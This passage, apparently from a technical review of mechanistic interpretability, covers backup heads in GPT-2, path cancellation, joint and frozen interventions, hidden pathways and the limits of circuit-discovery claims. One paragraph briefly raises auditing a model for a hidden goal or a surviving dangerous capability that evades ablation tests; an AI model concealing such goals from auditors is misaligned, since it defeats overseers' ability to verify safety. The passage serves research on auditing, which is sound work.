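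Measurements of the real backups fit this picture. When Gong and colleagues weakened all three name movers in steps of a quarter, the average margin lost by ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is nearly the same at every step, with no sign of a threshold. The backups aren't fully dormant, since ablating one lowers the margin even before the name movers are weakened.

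The architecture is another reason to expect a standing connection. Apart from the normalisation, the logits are a sum of what the heads write, so two heads can't form an OR gate there. A backup must write something different when the name movers are removed, which requires a route from the name movers to the backup. If this route has a negative sign, the name movers affect the output through two opposing routes, and the apparent redundancy is path cancellation. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond in this way, because they are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than the third, 10.0.

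Ahmad and colleagues found some evidence of such routes in the weights. Across the ten later heads, the strength of the response correlated at 0.82 with the alignment between the name movers' output and the weights that determine what each head attends to. Alignment with the weights that determine what each head copies showed no such correlation. The name movers therefore seem to influence where later heads attend.

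The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues give it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. In the dose experiment, however, its slope was −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, so it showed no clear response. The third name mover, 10.0, can't explain the difference, because it is in the same layer as 10.6 and so can't affect that head's output.

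The two studies' results may differ because the interventions differ. The dose experiment moves the name movers' outputs between their values for two names, so these heads always write some name. Setting their outputs to zero deletes everything they write. If head 10.6 writes less whenever any name has already been written, it would respond to the deletion but not to the swap. The two studies also measured contributions differently, so the first step would be to run both interventions on the same heads with the same measurement.

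To distinguish a switch from a standing response, researchers would need a separate curve for each head on each prompt, because an average over many switches with different thresholds can look like a straight line. Researchers could also amplify the name movers beyond their normal strength. The backups should then contribute less than in the intact model if the connection is standing, but the same amount if it is a switch that only responds to a loss. Neither study tried this, and very strong amplification would put the network in an unnatural state.

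A bend in a head's response curve wouldn't prove that the head contains a switch. Head 11.10's curve reversed direction in the dose experiment, but became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which passes much of the signal to head 11.10.

### A task with no compact backup

Not every behaviour has a backup of this kind. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The models had to continue a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" with a noun for a person, and one such as "The bridge was flooded by the" with a noun for an inanimate cause. Each model's score was the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

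In each model, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The circuit used 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. They then deleted the circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best circuit it found recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model.

Deleting such a large circuit could also delete the backup, so a second test is more informative. Punzo and colleagues deleted only the 20 most important connections and searched again. The best new circuits recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. Other sets of 20 highly ranked connections were much less important, since the model kept at least 58% of the difference when any one of these sets was deleted.

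The result differs sharply from the one for the name movers, but the two experiments removed different kinds of parts. The name movers are near the end of their circuit, and removing them leaves the information about the names available to other heads. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. Cutting this connection can deprive several later parts of the same information, even if any one of them could have done the job alone. The test is therefore good evidence against a second, independent route from the verb to the answer, but weak evidence about redundancy among the later parts.

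Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could also be spread over too many connections for their search to find. For a closer comparison with the name movers, one could remove only the late MLPs that write the preference to the logits and measure whether other late parts then contribute more.

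## Interventions that recover hidden links

Overwriting one variable at a time can't distinguish a missing arrow from one whose effect is canceled by an opposing route, but overwriting two or more in the same run (a joint intervention) often can. In July 2026, Mazaheri and colleagues published a discovery algorithm that relies on joint interventions instead of independence tests, under an assumption that allows effects to cancel.

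### Children with a single route

A variable $B$ is a most immediate child of $A$ if the arrow $A \to B$ is the only directed path from $A$ to $B$, so no other path can offset the effect. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that changing a variable changes the distribution of each of its most immediate children. The assumption does not require the change to affect the variable's other children or anything further downstream.

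Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child. If the variables are listed in causal order, the first child of $A$ in the list is a most immediate child, because any second path from $A$ to it would have to pass through an earlier child of $A$, and there isn't one.

The assumption must also hold while the experimenter keeps other variables fixed. Overwriting a variable cuts the arrows into it, which closes every route through it. If $A$ reaches a child by several routes, the experimenter can therefore make that child a most immediate child by overwriting one variable on each indirect route.

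In a linear model, a version of the assumption with a detection threshold $\lambda$ holds exactly when every coefficient is at least $\lambda$ in size, so sums such as $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$ no longer matter. If the coefficients are evenly spread between −1 and 1, the share of models that violate the assumption is at most $\lambda$ times the number of arrows. For the graph with one cause, eight intermediates and one effect, this bound is 16% at $\lambda = 0.01$, whereas over 99% of the same models violate strong faithfulness. The comparison is rough because $\lambda$ is a threshold on coefficients in the first case and on correlations in the second.

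### The algorithm

1. Overwrite each variable by itself, and draw an arrow to every other variable whose distribution changes.
2. Add an arrow wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another. This restores any arrow that cancellation hid in step 1, because a hidden arrow always runs parallel to a chain.
3. Go through the variables in causal order. For each candidate arrow $V_i \to V_j$, find the smallest set of other variables that blocks every indirect route from $V_i$ to $V_j$, and hold that set fixed by overwriting it.
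4. Now change $V_i$ as well. If $V_j$ doesn't respond, delete the arrow.

In the three-variable example, steps 1 and 2 give the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ and the candidate arrow $X_1 \to X_3$. To test this arrow, the experimenter holds $X_2$ fixed and changes $X_1$.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Average of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | Free to respond | 0 |
| Set to 1 | Free to respond | 0 |
| Set to 0 | Held at 0 | 0 |
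| Set to 1 | Held at 0 | 1 |

With $X_2$ fixed, $X_3$ changes by 1, which is the direct coefficient, so the algorithm keeps the arrow. If the true graph were only the chain, the last row would be 0 and the algorithm would delete the arrow.

The number of variables the experimenter has to change at once depends on $\kappa$. For each pair of variables without a direct arrow from the first to the second, some minimum number of other variables must be removed to block every route from the first to the second. $\kappa$ is the largest of these minimums in the graph. Each minimum also equals the largest number of routes between the pair that share no intermediate variable. $\kappa$ is 1 for a chain of three variables and 8 for the graph with eight intermediates.

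Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the whole graph with on the order of $|V|^2$ interventions, each on at most $\kappa + 1$ variables, where $|V|$ is the number of variables. They assume that the graph has no cycles or hidden common causes. For ten variables, the algorithm needs ten single interventions and at most 45 tests of candidate arrows.

If the experimenter can change only $k$ variables together, and $k$ is no larger than $\kappa$, the algorithm keeps a false arrow between any two variables that take $k$ or more others to separate. With only single interventions, for example, it can't distinguish $A \to B \to C$ from the same chain with an added arrow $A \to C$. These errors are all extra arrows, which are safer than missing ones for a reader who wants to rely on the absence of an arrow, provided that the assumption holds.

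Mazaheri and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows, with 1,000 samples per intervention. They counted each missing, extra or reversed arrow as an error. The algorithm made about four errors per graph when it could change any number of variables together and interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise. Two rival methods that also use independence tests each made more errors. With shifts of one standard deviation, all the methods did about equally well, because the responses were too small to detect reliably.

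A second experiment shrank the coefficients to between −0.1 and 0.1. The rival methods made 15 to 19 errors, while the new algorithm made about six once the shifts reached five standard deviations. Mazaheri and colleagues present this as a test under cancellation, but weak arrows seem more likely to have caused most of the rivals' errors. An effect along two arrows is at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ here, which could offset only the weakest direct arrows, whereas a correlation of 0.05 is easy to miss with 1,000 samples. Both experiments drew their coefficients at random, so neither shows how the algorithm performs on a system in which evolution or training has made effects cancel.

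### Freezing parts of a transformer

Steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary for a transformer, because the architecture already determines the candidate arrows. GPT-2 small has 11,298 connected pairs of heads and MLPs. Only 276 are connected only by a direct route: 144 pairs of a head and the MLP in its own layer, and 132 pairs of an MLP and a head in the next layer. Every other pair also has at least one indirect route whose effect could offset the direct effect.

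Holding the intermediate parts fixed is easy in a network. Researchers call it freezing when they reset a part to its value from the original run after changing something earlier. Path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues devised for the name task, uses freezing to test the link from one head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver):

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, and save the activations.
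2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, freeze all other heads, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt a third time, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

The second run overwrites all 144 heads at once. A joint intervention on 144 genes would be infeasible for a biologist, but in a forward pass, overwriting 144 heads takes no more compute than overwriting one. Large joint interventions matter because $\kappa$ can be very large in a transformer. A head in layer 0 and the last MLP have 143 other parts between them, each on its own two-step route, so $\kappa$ would be at least 143 if the direct link were missing.

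If the MLPs are frozen as well as the attention heads, one run can measure a sender's direct effect on every later head and MLP. The experimenter records each one's response but passes its frozen value to the residual stream. Measuring all 11,298 direct links would take 155 runs per prompt, one for each head and MLP except the last MLP, which has no later component to affect. In Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, and in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the MLPs recompute, so an effect counted as direct can combine opposing effects from two routes, one straight from head to head and one through an MLP.

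Because of the residual stream, a complete graph of direct links would be almost as dense as the compute graph, and step 4 would delete almost nothing. Researchers therefore still need a threshold, but it now applies to direct effects, so the meaning of a missing arrow is clearer. It means that changing the sender moves the receiver by less than the threshold when all other parts keep their original values. The graph keeps strong links that offset each other, but the weak links it omits can still add up. If a signal reached the last MLP by 143 routes and each contributed 0.01, the total would be 1.43.

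Freezing other inputs at their original values doesn't reveal redundant links. Suppose an OR gate with output $Y$ has inputs $A$ and $B$ that are copies of one signal. If we ablate $A$ and freeze $B$ at its original value, $Y$ doesn't change. This violates even intervention-immediacy faithfulness, because $A$ has no effect on $Y$ despite having only one route to it. Holding $B$ at its ablated value reveals the arrow from $A$ to $Y$, but would hide it if the gate were an AND gate. Methods that combine removing and restoring inputs therefore find more of a circuit than either does alone.

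### The cost of joint ablation

A researcher who doesn't know which parts of a network are redundant has to ablate parts in combination to find them. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, the number of combinations grows quickly as more parts are ablated together.

| Parts ablated together | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 156 |
| 2 | 12,090 |
| 3 | 620,620 |
| 4 | 23,738,715 |

Testing all pairs and triples is feasible for a model this small. Running every triple on 1,000 sentences of 15 tokens would take about 620 million forward passes, or roughly $2 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, which would take about six hours on a processor that sustained $10^{14}$ operations per second. But the same model's 36,864 MLP neurons form 679 million pairs, and larger models have far more parts.

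Removing three parts at once may also not be enough to reveal a link. If $m$ parts are each sufficient for an effect, the effect disappears only when all $m$ are removed. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads, and an exhaustive search would have to test about $9 \times 10^{15}$ groups of that size.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows why single ablations can't replace joint ones. The interaction between two parts is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Three parts have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The joint effect of $n$ parts has up to $2^n - 1$ terms, and separate ablations measure only $n$ of them.

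Interactions between heads can be larger than the heads' own effects. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with their values on prompts with unrelated names. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit is intact, ablating the 118 heads outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating those 118 heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, because they now push the output toward the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that this is intractable for current models.

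### Narrowing the search

The search becomes much smaller if a researcher already knows one of the redundant groups. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation starts from that known group, the primary set, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Testing each of the three name movers with each of the 141 other heads would take 423 joint ablations, more than conditional co-ablation needs in total, and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

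The result can depend on the replacement values. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers by substituting values from other prompts, the effect of ablating backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of ablating each of three other documented backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02. These three heads already copy the name in the intact model, so they look more like additional name movers than backups.

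Gradients can reduce the number of runs when the primary set is unknown. Ablating each part of GPT-2 small in turn and taking gradients in the ablated network would give estimates for all 12,090 pairs of parts from 156 ablated runs and 156 backward passes. These estimates treat the network as linear, so they miss its curvature. But *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four parts of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error in single-part estimates, which suggests that measuring a few parts exactly could correct most of the error.

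A researcher can also use the weights to decide which links to test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores how well the directions that one part writes to match the directions that a later part reads from. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ the reader's input matrix, the score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F \, \|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is between 0 and 1. For two randomly oriented parts, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, so in GPT-2 small a typical chance value of $C$ is about 0.036. Scoring all 630 million candidate pairs of heads, neurons and input or output matrices took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

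The map's strongest head-to-head couplings include the known circuits for copying repeated text, and ablating one group of strongly coupled heads destroyed 94.7% of this copying. But the map does not narrow a search much, because between 70% and 89% of head pairs are far from chance. Some of these pairs have directions that match less than chance, and a search could leave those until last. The map shows only which channels the weights permit, so a channel it identifies may carry nothing on a given prompt. It is less useful for finding redundancy, since two heads can back each other up by writing to the same later part, without either reading from the other.

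The third way to make the search easier is to vary a signal in steps instead of deleting it, which is how Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiment exposed counterweights. Smaller changes also weaken interactions. To a first approximation, an interaction is proportional to the product of the two changes' sizes, so halving both reduces it to a quarter. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a head's interaction with the rest of the network grew roughly in proportion to the change in its activation.

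But a milder change to the input can miss part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in a sentence instead of using unrelated ones, ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the effect of restoring them (a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for unrelated names). The four induction heads fell out of the top 26, though. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so these heads have little change to pass on.

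### States the network never reaches

The main objection to joint and frozen interventions is that they put the network in states that never occur in ordinary use. Resampling gives each part a value that it has on some prompt, but the combination of values may be new. Freezing nearly always creates a new combination, because a frozen part keeps its old output even though its input has changed.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations of a two-neuron layer fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first neuron's value from $(r, 0)$ with the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is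 $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution in real models.

Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the direction of the change. Others switch on what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. A small example shows how a joint or frozen intervention could be misleading:

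$$Y = A + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$$

If $A$ and $B$ are equal on every prompt, the second term is always zero and $Y$ equals $A$. Raising $A$ from 1 to 2 while freezing $B$ at 1 increases $Y$ from 1 to 12, and nearly all of the increase comes from the second term, which contributes nothing on any actual prompt.

Whether it is a mistake to include the arrow from $B$ to $Y$ depends on the claim. The arrow exists in the compute graph, so a researcher who wants to know how the network would respond to damage or editing should include it, but one describing how the network produces its usual answers should not. Grant and colleagues make the general point that the harm from an intervention depends on what it is supposed to establish.

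Distributed alignment search is a trained intervention that learns which directions in the activations to swap. Adding a penalty when training such interventions helps keep the edited activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a moderate penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. This lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

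In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers could detect interventions that succeed through a hidden pathway. They added such pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and adjusted them to stay inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch a pathway off to see whether an intervention had depended on it. Across 1.4 million interventions, the distance between the edited activation and natural ones was a poor indicator of this dependence. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway, because the edited activations in those cases tended to be closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes.

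A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they normally have when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test ranked a successful intervention that relied on a planted pathway above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges.

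In unmodified models, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, such as patching a whole activation, as depending heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. This answers the objection for ordinary patching on simple tasks. The exception was a trained intervention that could not use the main directions in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement.

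The result is much less reassuring for joint and frozen interventions. Liu and Chen changed the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and let everything afterwards respond. Freezing instead creates combinations of values that are each normal but don't normally occur together, and the test rarely detects these. When a planted pathway kept each neuron in its usual range, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of cases, compared with 80% to 94% for the more visible pathways. Restricting later neurons can also trigger self-repair, which would distort the measurement.

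Researchers can also reduce the risk by increasing the size of the intervention gradually, since an effect that appears with small changes is less likely to come from a pathway that only an extreme state activates. Or they can look for prompts on which two usually similar parts naturally differ. In the example above, a single natural prompt with $A$ greater than $B$ would show that the second term is in use.

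### Training for sparser connections

A different approach changes the network so that it has fewer links to test. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a gate on every attention link between two token positions. The training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to the original model's. In GPT-2, 0.22% of attention links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open.

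The resulting circuits were much smaller. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads were enough to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

Narrowing the search from 61 heads to nine reduces the number of pairs to ablate from 1,830 to 36, and the number of triples from 35,990 to 84. A researcher could test every combination of the nine with 512 runs per prompt.

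Those nine heads may not be the only ones that matter. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of replacing each one separately, so a dormant backup could be missing from both lists. The penalty might discourage redundancy, since a spare copy needs links of its own, but they measured circuit size, not self-repair. A gate that is closed for the current activations could also open after an intervention on an earlier part. Finally, the sparse model is a different network from the original, so a hidden link that training removed from the sparse model may still matter in the original.

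Making the weights sparse gives a stronger guarantee, because a connection with zero weight is missing from the compute graph on every prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. But these models have to be trained from scratch, are very inefficient to train and run, and, according to the paper, are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues report that it remains hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. The weight-sparse transformers paper also describes training a sparse model to match the internal activations of an existing dense one, so that researchers can study the sparse model instead. The absence of an arrow in the sparse model would then be certain, but it would carry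 over to the dense model only as far as the two compute the answer in the same way.

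## Which claims about a network survive

Many interpretability claims don't depend on missing arrows being reliable. The table lists seven common claims, roughly in order of how much they rely on faithfulness.

| Claim | Relies on faithfulness? | Effect of path cancellation | Effect of redundancy | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing this part changes the output on these prompts | No | Shrinks the measured effect or reverses its sign | Shrinks the measured effect | Try other replacement values and look at each prompt |
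| This subnetwork suffices for the behaviour | No | Lets the subnetwork omit influences that offset each other | Lets it keep one of several copies | Try other ablations and score each prompt |
| This part is necessary | Partly | Can hide a necessary part, or make a dispensable one look necessary | Makes the claim false, even for a part that normally does the work | Remove the part together with those that oppose it |
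| This part plays no role | Yes | Can make a false claim look true | Can make a false claim look true | Use joint interventions, and restore the part as well as removing it |
| There is no link from A to B | Yes | Hides the link behind other routes | Hides the link behind another cause of B | Freeze the routes between them, then change A with B's other causes present and absent |
| This is the only mechanism | Yes | Hides rivals whose net contribution is near zero | Makes the claim false | Delete the mechanism and search for another |
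| Removing this part will remove the behaviour elsewhere | Yes, on untested prompts | The balance may differ on other prompts | A backup may take over on other prompts | Repeat the removal on new kinds of prompt |

### Observed effects and observed absences

Suppose two runs use the same prompt and differ only in the value an experimenter gives to $A$. If the compute graph has no route from $A$ to $Y$, every calculation that leads to $Y$ is identical in both runs, and so is $Y$. A difference in $Y$ on a single prompt therefore proves that a route exists. We don't need to assume faithfulness to draw this conclusion, but we would need to assume it to conclude from an unchanged $Y$ that no route exists.

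One example is enough to show that a component $A$ has an effect, but a claim that $A$ plays no role must hold in every state of the rest of the network. If each of the other 155 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small can be either intact or ablated, there are $2^{155}$ states (about $4.6 \times 10^{46}$) for every prompt, and ablating $A$ in the otherwise intact model tests only one of them.

An opposing route can shrink an observed effect, and the intervention may have switched on a hidden pathway. "Overwriting this part changes the output" is therefore a safer claim than "the network uses this part to produce the output".

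A researcher can also observe sufficiency directly. If a subnetwork reproduces the behaviour while everything else is ablated, it suffices under that ablation. The parts outside it may still matter in the intact model.

Claims that a component is necessary are harder to establish. Suppose the preference for the right answer is $Y = 3 + A - B$, and an earlier part of the network sets both $A$ and $B$ to 5, so $Y = 3$. Removing $A$ alone gives −2, which reverses the preference, so $A$ looks necessary. But removing both $A$ and $B$ gives 3 again. Ablating $A$ alone does cause damage, but the network could produce the same preference without either component.

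Someone who studies how a model performs a task can learn a lot from positive findings, but an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release often needs to know that something is absent, such as a hidden goal that influences the model's actions or a dangerous ability that survived an attempt to delete it. A false all-clear is also less likely to be corrected than a false alarm, because it tends to end the testing, while a false alarm usually leads to more tests.

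Testing more prompts helps only up to a point. If an ablation changes nothing on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it has an effect on at most about 0.3% of prompts of that kind, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. Over a million uses, that still allows for about 3,000 cases. This bound also applies only to the ablation the auditor tried, and an attacker can choose prompts unlike those in the sample.

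### Stating what an experiment can show

Joshi and colleagues propose using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to keep claims within what the evidence supports. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

- An associational claim is about recorded data, for example that a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses.
- An interventional claim is about the result of a change, for example that replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts.
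- A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, for example that a different activation would have made the model refuse a prompt that it actually answered.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state each study's target quantity (the estimand), the interventions it uses or would need, and the set of explanations that its evidence can't tell apart (the equivalence class). This set depends on what the researcher can do. For example, a researcher without a magnet can't tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, because the two look and weigh the same.

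We can apply this to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the name task. Other papers often call it "the" circuit for indirect object identification.

- **Target quantity.** The share of the intact model's average logit difference that remains when all other heads are ablated. It is 87%.
- **Interventions.** Mean ablation of whole heads, one sentence template at a time.
- **Explanations it can't tell apart.** Any other set of heads that would score as well, and any other account of the 26 heads that predicts the same results.

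The evidence supports the claim that these 26 heads preserve most of the preference on these templates when the other heads write their average outputs. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ablations showed that the other heads also play a role.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a single attention head, 9.6. If the answer changes when the head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt with the names swapped, the head affects the behaviour under the tested conditions. Other routes through the network may also affect the behaviour, and the result may not hold for other sentences.

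The choice of intervention can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A claim about the effect of ablating neurons is therefore incomplete without the values that replaced their activations.

Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, which they say ordinary patching can't establish because it lacks a model of what to hold fixed. This seems too strict for parts of the compute graph. In a deterministic network, the prompt and the weights fix everything else, so rerunning a prompt without one attention head shows what would have happened on that prompt. The objection is stronger for concepts, because nobody knows exactly which activations the same model would have without the concept of honesty.

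They also ran a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to the methods behind them, with some human checking. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to imply a higher level than the method supports. The share fell to 47.0% when they excused claims whose only problem was a phrase such as "the circuit" or a conventional verb. For the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the average was 64%.

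These figures are rough, since estimates ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the classification. The paper is also inconsistent about the verb "encodes", which counts as counterfactual in its coding scheme but as associational in its checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand claims, and say it isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable.

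### Different graphs, one mechanism

The evidence against a unique graph is much stronger than the evidence against a unique mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour to within a small error. The proof relies on the enormous number of possible circuits.

In a simplified example, 30 edges each add between −0.5 and 0.5 to a logit. There are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, ways to choose which edges to keep, and every total lies between −15 and 15. If this range is divided into 3,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one interval must contain 357,914 or more of the choices. The totals within an interval differ by at most 0.01, which doesn't change the best answer when it has a comfortable lead.

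Real networks aren't simple sums, and the crowded interval may not contain the intact model's total. The theorem also doesn't show that a network has several mechanisms, since two sets of edges can give the same total just because the contributions that one of them omits cancel out.

Makou and colleagues used their 75 copying circuits to test whether different graphs mean different mechanisms. Each prompt in the copying task contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers created five conditions by drawing all the tokens in a prompt from one of four frequency ranges or from a control mix that followed natural frequencies.

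In the table, overlap is the number of arrows that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The gains are how much accuracy rose when Makou and colleagues took the core of arrows found in all five conditions and added arrows found in only one.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain in own condition | Gain in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
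| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Arrows that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Only about 1% of the condition-specific arrows appeared in all three extractions for their condition, so the search probably found most of them by chance.

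In a second test, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time at the best layer. Whether the two prompts had the same token frequency made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

These methods could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also built a task that requires two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow a cue at the start of the prompt. One cue meant copying from the prompt, and the other meant answering from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers.

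In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Arrows specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore be used to distinguish different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results like those for copying, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over between frequencies.

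The removal results are also good evidence that the alternatives share essential arrows. Deleting a copying circuit left accuracy at zero in 69 of 75 cases, and at no more than 1 in 225 in the other six. If the model had a separate second circuit, deleting the first should usually have left the second working, unless the remaining parts interfered. The model could still have several routes that all depend on the same early step.

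Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results support two explanations for the differing graphs: the search is unstable, and many small subgraphs can do the same job. The results are also compatible with the model having several independent pathways, but don't establish that it does. Their circuits don't distinguish between token positions or between features within a part, so mechanisms could still differ at those levels.

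In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of arrows appeared in all three extractions for the same condition. An arrow's absence from one extraction is therefore weak evidence even about what the next extraction would find. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the arrows that appear in most of them.

When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, including connections that the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Researchers who claim that a subnetwork suffices should therefore specify whether they mean the selected parts with all their outgoing connections or only the selected connections.

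### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When researchers have several graphs, they usually choose the one with the highest circuit faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by running four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models, and ten used small models with known circuits. For each task, the paper compared circuits of the same size.

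They ranked each pair of circuits by a standard circuit faithfulness score, based on how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts. They also ranked each pair by how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer on 100 new prompts, except in the task of naming a later year, where they counted valid answers. When they used resample ablation on the pretrained models, the circuit rated more faithful gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

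Most of these mistakes were small, with the preferred circuit worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Geng and colleagues used three replacement values per prompt, so on most of these tasks 1 point is three answers out of 300. Different prompts or a few near ties between answers could explain many such reversals. Zero ablation caused larger problems. For one method, it misranked 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points.

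Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ablating everything outside a circuit, which gives the circuit's parts unusual inputs that some circuits tolerate better than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the excluded signals to their intact values. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically the 17 connections into a single part.

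This shows that a few omitted connections can determine which circuit looks better. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it had many chances to succeed. A useful comparison would be how often the same restorations make a correct ranking wrong.

Geng and colleagues' data show that many graphs can behave similarly. On the name task, 30 runs of one gradient-based method gave 30 different circuits, each with 963 edges, which matched the model's answers 98.07% of the time on average. The published circuit matched 99.00%. Two circuits that differ by one edge count as different here, so the number 30 doesn't show how much they differ. The study also doesn't establish that different graphs share one mechanism. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the model's answers without recovering how the model produces them.

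Other experiments suggest that uniqueness varies between prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the neuron groups that such a study would report, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

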